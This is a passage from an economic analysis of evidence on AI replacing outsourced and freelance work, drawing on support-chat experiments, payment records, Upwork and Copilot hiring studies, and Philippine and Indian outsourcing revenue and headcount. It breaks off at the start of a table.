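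Only 5.8% of the chats were standard enough for the agent. Of those it received, it finished 35% without human help, or about 2% of all chats. An older chatbot had already dealt with some of the easiest enquiries, so the mix of chats was harder than it would be at a company automating its support for the first time.

On suitable chats, average duration fell by about 15%, but customers' ratings dropped by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were not significantly more likely to get in touch again about the same problem. The workers who supervised the agent received slightly better ratings on their other chats, perhaps because they could give those customers more attention.

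The table compares each kind of AI chat with similar chats handled entirely by people. The paper reports its logarithmic results as percentages without converting them, which overstates the largest fall in duration as 64.6%, so the changes in duration shown here are converted to true percentages.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
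| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected an unhappy customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

Escalating a chat to a worker worked well when the agent couldn't solve the problem, although the customer had to wait longer. It worked badly when the customer was already annoyed. The software tended to detect annoyance late in the chat, and workers who took over at that point sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. A company may therefore get better results by escalating sooner, even if its workers handle more chats.

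The comparison between kinds of escalation is weaker evidence than the overall result, because the researchers randomised workers, not escalations. Customers who became angry during a chat may have been angrier from the start. Matching these chats with human chats on the same subject can't fully correct for that.

Alibaba also paid its workers for every suitable chat, whether they or the agent handled it, so having the agent write the replies didn't in itself lower the labour cost per chat. The company may still have benefited from faster service.

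*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) measures labour more directly. In its live test, AI completed some support sessions alone and left the rest to human operators. Operators spent 139 seconds of active time per customer, 39% less than the 227 seconds in a group without AI. If labour costs $12 an hour, that saves 29 cents per customer, so the AI must cost less than that to save money overall. At $36 an hour, the limit rises to 88 cents.

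### Effects that take a year to appear

A short experiment can miss harm that appears or persists after it ends. One unusually long study covers debt collection, which companies often outsource. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) followed borrowers of a Chinese consumer lender for a year after they missed a payment. The lender randomly assigned some overdue debts to AI callers until the fifth day and to human callers after that. Human callers handled the other debts throughout.

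By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10, after people had taken over, and to 0.8 points by day 30, then barely changed for the rest of the year. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also 1–2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments, so a company that looked only at the first month would have missed most of those late payments.

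One explanation is that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. Fewer borrowers promised the AI that they would pay, and those who did were less likely to keep the promise. The AI callers dated from around 2021 and would sound crude today, but a more fluent voice might not solve this problem if borrowers knew they were talking to an AI.

Another pair of randomised experiments in debt collection gave very different results. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports that AI callers collected 49–94% more than human workers when the emotion in their voices suited the situation. Those callers didn't reveal that they were AI, so a company that has to disclose this can't assume it would get the same benefit.

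The follow-up at PSG was much shorter. Staying for a month is a useful sign that a new worker suits the job, but turnover in the industry is so high that it is weak evidence of who will still be there after a year. Applicants may also learn which answers work well with the AI and share them, which could make its interviews less informative.

### Rare errors and the client's decision

Even a randomised experiment can be too small to measure how often rare, serious losses occur. Alibaba's agent handled 11,069 chats in the experiment. Even if none of them had caused a serious loss, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,700. At that rate, losses of $40,000 each, like the misdirected payment in the invoice example, would add about $11 to the average cost of a chat, whereas a Manila worker handles a whole case for $2.

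A company would need about 235,000 chats in each group to tell reliably whether an agent doubles the rate of rare but expensive errors from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. It would also have to discover the errors, some of which might come to light only after the trial. For such errors, limiting what the agent can do is more practical than waiting for enough losses to measure their rate.

These experiments also can't show whether a client will end its outsourcing contract. PSG included applicants for all 43 clients, and each client's decision to renew would depend on the whole service, not on one group of applicants. To measure the effect on contracts, a provider would have to introduce agents for some randomly chosen clients and not others, then follow both groups until their contracts came up for renewal. With 43 clients, even that experiment could detect only a large difference.

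## Payment and hiring records from firms and freelance platforms

When a company replaces a freelancer with AI, its accounts show payments to the freelancer stopping and payments to an AI company starting, even if it never announces the change. Payment and hiring records can therefore show what thousands of companies chose to do, which an experiment inside one firm can't. But nobody assigned AI to these companies at random, and one that stops hiring freelancers may have given the work to AI, run short of money or finished the project.

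### Difference-in-differences

Most studies of these records use difference-in-differences. Researchers pick one group that AI should affect strongly and another that it should affect less. They measure how much each group changed after AI arrived and attribute the difference between the two changes to AI.

Suppose companies that mostly hired freelance writers cut freelancers from 10% of their spending to 4% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while companies that mostly hired freelance photographers went from 10% to 8%. The writers' clients cut 6 percentage points and the photographers' clients cut 2, so the method's estimate of AI's effect is a fall of 4 points.

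This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before ChatGPT. If the writers' clients were already cutting back faster in 2021, part of the 4 points probably comes from that older trend. The estimate will also be wrong if something else affected one group more at the same time, such as a slump in the industry that hires the most writers.

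### What Ramp's customers stopped buying

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), Ramp's director of applied sciences, applied this method to payments that Ramp's customers made through its company cards and invoice software. The records run from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025 and show what each company paid seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and two AI suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stevens included only companies that had bought from a freelance marketplace in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

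Freelance marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI suppliers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025.

These totals don't establish that AI replaced the freelancers. The AI share rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the AI money can't have come from freelance budgets. Freelance spending in dollars began to shrink only around the third quarter of 2024, so some of the earlier fall in its share came from companies spending more on other things. The sample also includes buyers who stopped after early 2022 but none who started later, so freelance spending could have fallen even without AI. For example, a company that needed a logo in 2022 might not need another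 in 2025.

Stevens divided the companies into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in the second quarter of 2022, reasoning that companies that spend more on freelancers have more to gain from learning to use AI. Stevens describes the top group as companies that spent at least 75% of their money on freelancers. That seems implausibly high for a quarter of the sample, so the group may instead be the top quarter of companies ranked by that share.

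Stevens then ran two difference-in-differences regressions, one for the share of spending on freelancers and one for the share on AI. Both adjust for each company's usual level of spending and for changes that affected every company in the same quarter. By the third quarter of 2025, the top group had cut its freelance share by 15 percentage points and raised its AI share by 0.8 points, compared with the least exposed companies.

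### Testing the three-cent figure

The rate at which companies swapped freelancers for AI is the rise in their AI spending divided by the fall in their freelance spending. Stevens's headline figure is that the most exposed companies spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less they spent on freelancers, but the paper's other figures don't match this.

| Basis | Extra AI spending per $1 cut from freelancers | Freelance cut per extra $1 of AI |
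|---|---|---|
| Stevens's ratio for the top group | $0.03 | $33 |
| Stevens's "20 to 25x" saving | $0.04–0.05 | $20–25 |
| Reported effects of 0.8 and 15 points | $0.05 | $19 |
| Stevens's ratio for the next group | $0.30 | $3.30 |

Rounding doesn't explain the gap between $0.03 and $0.05, because any values that round to 0.8 and 15 give a ratio of at least $0.048. The next group's ratio is ten times the headline figure, but that group cut its freelance share by only 2 points, and its result was statistically significant only in the last quarter. Stevens thinks the true ratio probably lies between the two groups' ratios, which would mean a saving of 70% to 97%.

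A bigger problem is that the regressions measure changes in percentage points. Suppose a slump led every company to halve its freelance spending for reasons unrelated to AI. A company that spent 30% of its budget on freelancers would cut 15 points, while one that spent 1% would cut half a point. The 14.5-point difference would then appear in the regression as an effect of AI.

Technology jobs, at least, were in a slump at about that time. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that technical hiring at 5,414 large firms began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Stevens's most exposed companies had also spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so they seem to have been cutting back already. Stevens acknowledges this but points out that the later fall was much larger and lasted. If AI caused only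 a third of the 15-point fall, the ratio would be $0.16 instead of $0.05.

The AI spending figure in the ratio is probably too low as well. Stevens left out Google, Meta and Microsoft because their AI products were hard to separate from their other products. If a company spent as much on those suppliers' AI as on OpenAI and Anthropic, its ratio would double. Stevens notes that the records also omit what a company pays engineers to build and maintain its AI systems.

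The time of ordinary employees may matter even more. Suppose a company replaces $1,000 of freelance work with $30 of AI, but an employee who costs $36 an hour spends ten hours writing instructions and correcting the results. The replacement then costs $390 and saves 61%, not 97%. With $300 of AI, the saving would be 34%. Payment records also can't show whether the work was as good.

The study is still good evidence that companies that depended heavily on freelancers cut back on them more and bought more AI than other companies did. But $0.03 isn't a reliable estimate of the cost of replacing a dollar of outsourced work, and a company that based its budget on it would probably overspend.

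### Demand for freelancers on Upwork

Economists found changes in freelance platforms' job posting and hiring records within months of ChatGPT's release. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu examined 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023. Postings for work that AI could easily do fell 21% relative to "manual-intensive" work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The researchers included data entry, one of the most commonly outsourced tasks, in the manual-intensive comparison group, so they didn't measure AI's effect on it.

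Other early results were smaller or more mixed. Hui and co-authors report in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to generative AI got 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less, with larger losses for experienced freelancers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market* reports that demand for writing and translation fell, demand for chatbot development nearly tripled, and total demand for freelancers rose.

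Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They ranked types of work by how much of it a language model could do, then compared changes in the more and less exposed types. Demand for the exposed types fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

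Siddiq and Zhang focused more on whom clients hired. They built a model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer will get, based on the freelancer's posted hourly rate and their skills and record, including education, past jobs and ratings. They measured how much each contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, skills and record became 7.8% less important in the most exposed work, compared with work that AI can't do, and the hourly rate became 1.1% more important. Both effects were largest towards the end of the period.

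The 1.1% refers to how well price predicts hiring, not to a change in freelancers' rates. Clients did shift towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang think AI makes different people's work more alike, which gives clients less reason to pay extra for a strong profile.

If AI makes freelancers' work more similar in quality, it could help some offshore workers. A client in Ohio who expects similar work from two freelancers using the same AI has more reason to hire the cheaper one, who may live in Manila. This is only a possibility, because cheaper freelancers don't all live in low-wage countries.

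The sample makes the 7% fall hard to interpret. Siddiq and Zhang collected all the profiles in March 2026, so freelancers who had already closed their accounts are missing, and the study may understate the losses. The sample also excludes about 151,000 of the 202,000 profiles because their owners started no contracts in 2022. Many of these profiles probably belong to newcomers. If AI helped newcomers take work exposed to AI from established freelancers, the study would show a fall in demand even if clients bought as much as before.

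A freelancer can lose work to a competitor who uses AI without the client buying any less from people. Something like this may have happened in a study described by Knowledge at Wharton, in which existing freelancers placed less than half as many bids but total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady.

Siddiq and Zhang also had to use rates from March 2026 for hiring decisions made years earlier. They found that rates were fairly stable over time. But a freelancer who lost clients and then cut prices would appear to have been cheap all along, so the measured shift towards cheap freelancers would be too small.

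### Small jobs and AI projects

Upwork's management said on the company's first-quarter 2026 earnings call that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The article's examples include translating an ordinary document, designing a poster and writing a few product descriptions. A client can do these with a chatbot in less time than it takes to choose a freelancer.

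Huxiu also cites the data company Vollna, which analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, with declines of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

GigRadar's *Quarterly report · Q2 2026* (2026), from a company that sells software for finding work on Upwork, reports that job postings fell 14.2% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Unlike in the count above, postings for jobs under $100 fell least. Those for jobs worth more than $5,000 fell most, by 18.8%, and expert-level postings fell faster than entry-level ones.

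The two accounts could both be right if many clients with small jobs had already left by early 2026, since GigRadar compares only two consecutive quarters. Also, Upwork's management was describing clients' activity on contracts, while GigRadar counts postings, which may never lead to a hire.

GigRadar's split by type of work helps more in judging whether AI is responsible. Postings for work that a freelancer delivers as a single file fell 19.9%, while those for work that needs a live person fell 1.6%. A general slump should have reduced both. The gap is what one would expect if AI had done the missing work, but it doesn't prove that AI did.

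The newest study of how demand for freelancers is changing is by OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a stake in the answer. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reported in November 2026 that clients were asking for different mixes of skills and setting larger budgets for projects that involved AI. According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), AI-related postings had about 52% higher fixed budgets than other postings for the same kind of work in the same month. Their hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but the hourly rates that clients offered were only 1.5% higher.

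AI projects are therefore bigger, but they pay about the same per hour. However, an older Upwork article, *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, reports that freelancers on AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than others. That figure compares all AI work with all other work. AI work probably includes a lot of programming, while other work includes a lot of data entry, so much of the 40% may be the usual pay difference between those fields.

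Growth in AI work can also lower the price of each job. Huxiu reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year while average revenue per contract fell 13%. If so, total revenue from this work rose about 65%, but a freelancer needed more contracts to earn the same amount.

OpenAI sells tools that clients might use instead of freelancers, and Upwork depends on clients to keep hiring freelancers. Both benefit if the public believes that AI changes freelance work without destroying it. They also have a commercial partnership. The Letter Two's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026) describes an Upwork app inside ChatGPT that finds freelancers and drafts job postings. In its article, Upwork called AI substitution "real, but limited and transitional". Upwork management's remarks about small contracts are more credible because they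 were bad news for shareholders.

### Hiring programmers after buying an AI assistant

Raymond and Dillon studied employees instead of freelancers and were better able to separate AI's effect from other factors. The 5,414 multinational firms in their study employ 38% of American programmers. All of them stored their code on Microsoft's platform GitHub before it launched its AI assistant Copilot for large companies in January 2023. Copilot answered questions about existing code and suggested code as programmers typed.

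Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would have been misleading, because the buyers had hired much faster during the 2021 boom and then slowed down more sharply. Using ChatGPT's release as the dividing date, Raymond and Dillon found that buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to other firms, but that their technical workforce was 6.7% larger. The first result could be used to argue that AI destroys jobs, and the second that it creates them.

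They solved this by using the date on which each firm was due to review its GitHub contract. A large company's lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve new software, and they are already working together during a contract review, so firms were more likely to buy Copilot after one. GitHub had set the dates before Copilot existed, so a firm with a review in February and one with a review in October should have had similar hiring trends apart from any effect of Copilot.

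Twelve months after their reviews, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Assuming the whole fall came from the roughly one firm in five that bought Copilot because of the review, Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly hiring at those firms fell 29%, from about 55 new technical workers to 39.

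The 29% estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so on its own it doesn't rule out that Copilot had no effect. The 7.6% fall is more precise, and several checks support it. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring. The later reviews didn't affect the hiring of accountants, which a general hiring freeze would probably have reduced.

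The effect on junior programmers is clearer. Hiring fell for junior workers in coding-heavy jobs, including testing, but not for junior workers in other technical jobs or for experienced programmers. At firms that bought Copilot because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding work is easier to hand to AI because it consists of separate tasks that someone else can specify and check. Outsourced programming and testing often consist of such tasks too.

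The firms didn't dismiss more people, and their technical workforce didn't shrink measurably in the first year. A company can gradually reduce the number of people who do a task by hiring fewer juniors, without dismissing anyone. An outsourcing provider could do this much faster because its staff turnover is high.

Copilot was also only one reason for the fall in technical hiring. Across the whole sample, quarterly hiring fell 29% between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10–19% of that fall to Copilot if they count only the effect of the contract reviews, or about half if they assume every buyer responded as strongly as those that bought because of a review. A simple comparison of vacancies before and after ChatGPT could therefore have overstated AI's contribution to the fall at least twofold.

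Dillon works for Microsoft Research, and a Microsoft Research fellowship partly funded Raymond's work. That connection gave the researchers access to records of who bought Copilot and when, which outsiders don't have. Microsoft seems unlikely to gain from a finding that its product reduces entry-level hiring, except among buyers who want to cut costs.

### Programmers in India

About 58% of the firms had technical workers in India. Raymond and Dillon saw reasons why AI could either increase or reduce hiring there. An AI assistant can make offshore programmers more useful by helping them understand an unfamiliar system when their US colleagues are asleep. But firms tend to send well-specified coding abroad, and AI does that kind of work best.

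Four quarters after a contract review, technical hiring was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in the firms' home countries. The difference between the two isn't statistically significant. A 95% confidence interval for the India estimate would run from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%. The results provide no evidence that Copilot moved hiring to India, but they don't rule out a large shift in either direction.

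These workers are also on the firms' own payrolls, so their jobs are offshored but not outsourced. If a bank pays an Indian IT services company to maintain its software, the programmers work for the IT company and don't count as the bank's hires. The sample also leaves out hiring by Indian providers, because it includes only firms headquartered in the Americas or Europe. A bank that stopped hiring junior programmers because it had outsourced their work would look the same in these records as one that had given the work to AI.

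Employment data for India also come from online professional profiles, which cover North America and Europe better than India. A larger sample from the same source might give a more precise estimate, but it would still count employees rather than outsourcing contracts.

### Freelance orders and process contracts

Freelance spending is one of the first places to look for substitution by AI because buyers can easily stop hiring. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Hui said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), which contrasts freelancers with full-time employees. Leaving a BPO provider is harder for a client that may have signed for several years, connected its accounting system to the provider's and closed the department that used to do the work.

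If such contracts last three years and renewal dates are spread evenly, only about a third of clients reach the end of a contract in any year. Even if every client wanted to switch to agents immediately, payments to providers would take three years to disappear. A small effect on BPO spending in the first year could therefore be followed by a very large one or by no further effect, so a provider can't predict how many clients it will lose from how quickly the freelance market changes.

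Most of the records also come from a time when agents were much weaker. Ramp's data end in September 2025 and the Copilot hiring data end in June 2025. In October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which excluded writing because AI could already do much of it. Agents working alone therefore probably did little of the work that Ramp's customers had stopped buying. Where AI replaced freelancers, an employee using a chatbot more likely did the work.

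When an employee uses ChatGPT to write product descriptions that a freelancer used to write, the company still pays for the employee's time. This differs from the replacement that agent vendors propose. It is practical for a few descriptions a month, but a company that outsources 100,000 invoices a year can't have its managers paste them into a chatbot. It needs software that runs the process and handles exceptions.

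Ramp could test this more directly. Two thirds of the spending in its data goes by bank transfer, the usual way for American companies to pay business suppliers, so it could probably identify payments to BPO providers. If it also knew when contracts were due for renewal, it could compare clients whose contracts came up early with those still waiting, much as Raymond and Dillon did with GitHub. It would need to include spending on payroll and on AI from every supplier to find out whether clients that left their BPO providers saved money.

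If a provider replaces clerks with its own agent but keeps charging per invoice, the replacement would still not show up in client payments. To detect it, researchers need to compare the provider's revenue with its headcount.

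## Employment and revenue in the Philippine and Indian outsourcing industries

A provider that replaces clerks with its own agent will earn more revenue per worker if it keeps its contracts and its prices don't fall. In principle, anyone can look for this increase in India and the Philippines, the two largest outsourcing countries, because trade associations and listed companies publish revenue and headcount.

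Some kinds of replacement don't change revenue per worker. If a client drops its provider and runs an agent itself, the provider loses revenue and workers together. If the provider automates but passes all the savings on to clients, its revenue falls in line with its headcount. Rising revenue per worker may therefore be a sign of automation, but a flat ratio doesn't rule it out.

### Jobs and revenue in the Philippines

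The main Philippine figures come from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP). In 2025 the industry employed about 1.9 million people, up 4% from 1.82 million a year earlier (Manila Bulletin, 2026), and earned about $40 billion.

Most of these people work in contact centres and related services. *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) gives figures from the sector's association. The contact-centre workforce grew from 1.62 million to 1.68 million in 2025, a gain of more than 60,000 jobs, and the association expects about 1.73 million in 2026. Contact centres had nearly nine tenths of the industry's workers but only about three quarters of its new jobs, so the rest of the industry seems to have grown faster, though the totals are too rounded to show by how much.

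In 2022, IBPAP set a target of 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. In July 2026, it replaced that target with a range of 1.85–2.14 million workers and $43.3–50.5 billion (IBPAP, 2026). At the bottom of that range, the industry would employ fewer people than it did in 2025. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, called the new projections more "honest", according to the Inquirer. In *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets*, Cruz (2026) reports that Madrid attributed the cut to the rapid adoption of AI, buyers taking longer to decide, and competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt, Poland and Colombia.

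| Year | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40 billion | 1.90 million | $21,100 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $42.3 billion | 1.96 million | $21,600 |
| 2027 (forecast) | $45.3 billion | 1.99 million | $22,800 |
| 2028, low scenario | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |
| 2028, high scenario | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, original target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |

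Revenue per worker is almost identical in all three scenarios for 2028. IBPAP has therefore lowered its estimate of how much business the country will win, but it expects each worker to bring in about as much as it expected in 2022, before agents could do much office work. If IBPAP had assumed in the low scenario that providers would automate heavily and keep their prices the same, revenue per worker would be well above that in the high scenario. Cruz reports that IBPAP based the low scenario on policies that put off investors, a shortage of talent, poor infrastructure and the difficulty of doing business, all of which could reduce the country's outsourcing work even without AI.

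In both scenarios, revenue per worker rises by 11–12% in three years. That would happen if AI removed a tenth of the labour and prices stayed the same. But the rise is less than 4% a year, and ordinary inflation or a shift towards better-paid work, such as healthcare and finance, could account for much of it.

The original target was also very ambitious. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan calculates that reaching 2.5 million from 2025's level would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. The new upper figure requires about 4%, close to the actual rate in 2025. He concludes that the cut to the target looks partly like a correction of over-optimistic expectations and doesn't establish that AI has reduced employment.

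### Has revenue pulled away from employment?

Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, argues that the Philippine industry's revenue is growing faster than its workforce because providers automate more and clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours. The gap has been small in past years, and it narrowed from 1 percentage point in 2023, when revenue grew 9.2% and employment 8.2%, to 0.6 points in 2025, when they grew 5% and 4.4%. IBPAP forecasts a much larger gap in 2027, with revenue growing about 7% and employment 1.5%.

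The slowdown since 2023 is also hard to attribute to automation by the providers. If they had used AI to handle the same growth in work with fewer people, employment growth should have fallen much more than revenue growth, but both fell by about four percentage points. Weaker demand would have that effect, but so would AI if it lowered prices or led clients to keep work in-house.

IBPAP's total also includes global capability centres, which are offices that foreign companies own and run themselves, so their work is offshored but not outsourced. If a client ended its contract with a BPO provider and hired the same number of people in its own Manila office, the national total would not change. Manila Bulletin reports that there are about 160 of these centres. Ammachchi puts the number of jobs they have created at more than 20,000, about 1% of the industry's workforce, but Madrid expects the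 industry's growth in 2026 to depend on their expansion, according to Manila Bulletin.

Call-centre companies show signs of both expansion and contraction. Ammachchi reports that Concentrix has announced a site in Quezon City with an expected 4,000 jobs, and that Omega Healthcare, which handles administrative work for American healthcare companies, is talking about doubling its Philippine staff to 5,000. TTEC, an American call-centre company, has allegedly put at least 1,500 workers on "floating status", which lets Philippine employers suspend people for up to six months without dismissing them. About 400 Wipro employees in Cebu were also on floating status late last year, and the company alleged poor performance.

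Former TTEC workers say they lost their jobs because the telecoms company Verizon ended its contract, which doesn't establish that an AI agent took over the work. The two groups together make up only 0.1% of the industry's workforce. But Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, so there may be many more cases. Companies that count suspended workers as employees also report more staff than they have work for.

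### Hiring at the Indian software services firms

India's large providers concentrate on software, including maintenance and testing, the work that clients find easiest to specify. The five biggest, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Tech Mahindra and Wipro, employ more than a million people. Together they added 16,055 employees from April to September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

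This fivefold increase is weak evidence about demand, because layoffs at TCS lowered the 2025 figure. The company decided that year to cut nearly 20,000 jobs. If all of those employees left between April and September, the five companies would have added about 23,000 people without the layoffs, more than they added in 2026.

The time of year also helps, because the companies take on most of their new graduates in the second half of the calendar year. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs, who makes this point in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026), sees "no material evidence" that AI has changed how they operate or staff their work. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research company UnearthInsight, expects the five companies to add fewer than 30,000–40,000 people in the full financial year, the lowest in a decade. But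 he says headcount is still growing roughly in line with revenue, as it would if the companies were selling labour much as before.

TCS added 4,258 people between July and September and ended with 598,056 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). Over the previous year, 13.3% of its staff had left. At that rate, about 20,000 people leave every quarter, so TCS must have hired around 24,000 to grow by that much. It could have cut its workforce by more than 3% in three months just by not replacing the people who left.

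New hires at TCS and its rivals may not be doing the work of those who left. Neeti Sharma, head of the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring among people with five to twelve years' experience in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and basic technical support. She says AI is reducing the need for routine work in these roles. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall is down 3%.

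New graduates, on the other hand, make up 60–65% of the five companies' net additions. Infosys hired 8,000 in six months and still expects to reach 20,000 for the year. This differs from what Raymond and Dillon found among companies that bought GitHub Copilot, where the fall in hiring was among junior programmers. One possible reason is that a provider under pressure to lower its prices can save money by replacing a tester who has ten years' experience with a graduate who uses AI. Wipro is an exception so far. It had hired only 1,000 graduates from campuses by October, compared with 7,500 in all of the previous year, although it plans to catch up by March.

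Headcount also leaves out subcontractors, so it understates the labour a company uses. It can overstate the work available because it includes employees who are waiting for a project, known as the "bench". TCS's finance chief, Samir Seksaria, said the company had hired more subcontractors and was keeping a larger bench.

### Lower prices and steady margins

Most of the latest growth in rupee revenue at TCS and Infosys came from a weaker rupee, since these companies bill largely in dollars and other foreign currencies. TCS's revenue for July to September rose 11.2% to about 732 billion rupees, according to Business Today's *TCS Q2 FY27 results* (2026), and Reuters' *India’s Infosys lowers annual revenue growth forecast* (2026) puts Infosys's increase at 10.7%. Growth in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates, was much lower. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold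 margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, gives the figures for all five companies.

| July–September 2026 | Revenue growth on a year earlier, constant currency | Operating margin | Change in headcount over the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 2.8% | 24% | +4,258 |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21% | +4,480 |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% | Rise |
| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% | +1,928 |
| Wipro | 0.6% (IT services) | 16.5% | Fall |

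Outsourcing companies are fairly open about AI's effect on prices. Infosys cut its FY27 revenue growth forecast from 1.5–3% to 1–2%. EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Revenue Growth Forecast to 1%-2% as Pricing Pressure Persists* (2026) attributes the cut to soft volumes and to clients wanting a share of the productivity savings. HCLTech told analysts it could "very effectively offset the AI-related deflation". Venu Lambu, chief executive of the IT company LTM, said competition for large traditional contracts had pushed prices to a level that was becoming "a bit unmanageable".

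Falling prices are some of the best evidence here that AI is reducing the labour in outsourced work, or at least that clients believe it is. They also make revenue a poor measure of how much work the providers do. If Infosys does the same work for a client at a 10% discount, its revenue from that client falls by 10%.

Steady margins suggest that costs are falling along with prices. A provider that earns $100 and spends $76 has TCS's 24% margin. If it cuts its price to $90, it must cut its costs to $68.40 to keep that margin. It could do this by using fewer people or lower-paid ones. The weaker rupee probably also helped, because the companies pay most of their staff in rupees. Dhruvaraj reports that the companies credit automation and tighter cost control, but they don't say how much each saved.

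The companies are also selling more AI work. HCLTech's "advanced AI" revenue reached $219 million in the quarter, up 78% from a year earlier. Business Standard puts TCS's AI revenue at $3.1 billion, or just over 10% of its total revenue. That must be an annual rate, since TCS's total revenue for the quarter was about $7.7 billion. AI revenue has no standard definition, so some of it may be work the companies would once have sold under another name.

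### Growth as evidence against replacement

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, the effect would appear first in India and the Philippines. According to Rogelberg, Slok cites Philippine call-centre employment, which rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to 2 million, a figure that seems to be IBPAP's total for the whole industry. He also cites unemployment, which fell between 2021 and July 2026 from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India.

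The unemployment rates add little to the argument. Both countries were still recovering from the pandemic in 2021, so unemployment would probably have fallen anyway. The rates also cover too many workers to show the effect clearly. If 100,000 Filipino outsourcing workers lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by about 0.2 percentage points in a labour force of roughly 50 million.

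Slok's figures for the industry itself are better evidence. He attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, Slok says, AI makes each customer contact cheaper, so companies serve more customers through more channels.

Others think replacement is beginning in the same industry, because a provider that needs less labour would recruit fewer people and lower its prices before shrinking. Prices in India fit this pattern, but the hiring data are less clear, since the Indian companies are cutting experienced staff in routine roles while still recruiting graduates. Punongbayan recommends watching entry-level hiring in the Philippines. He cites a Stanford study of American payrolls in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of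 their peers, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. The Stanford researchers describe this as an early indicator, not proof that AI was the cause.

### How employment can rise while AI takes over tasks

Suppose a provider in Manila has 1,000 workers who handle a million support cases a year. Each case consists of ten tasks of equal length, such as verifying the customer, finding the order and writing up the result. If an AI agent takes over two of the ten tasks, the labour per case falls by 20%, and the provider would need 800 workers to handle the same number of cases.

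But the provider also lowers its price by 15%, and its clients send it 30% more cases. It now needs 1,300 × 0.8, or 1,040, workers. Its revenue has risen by 10.5% and its employment by 4%, about as much as employment rose in the Philippines in 2025, even though the agent does a fifth of the tasks in every case.

Whether AI created or destroyed jobs at this provider depends on how many cases the clients would have sent without it.

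| Growth in cases without AI | Workers needed without AI | Workers with AI | Effect of AI on jobs |
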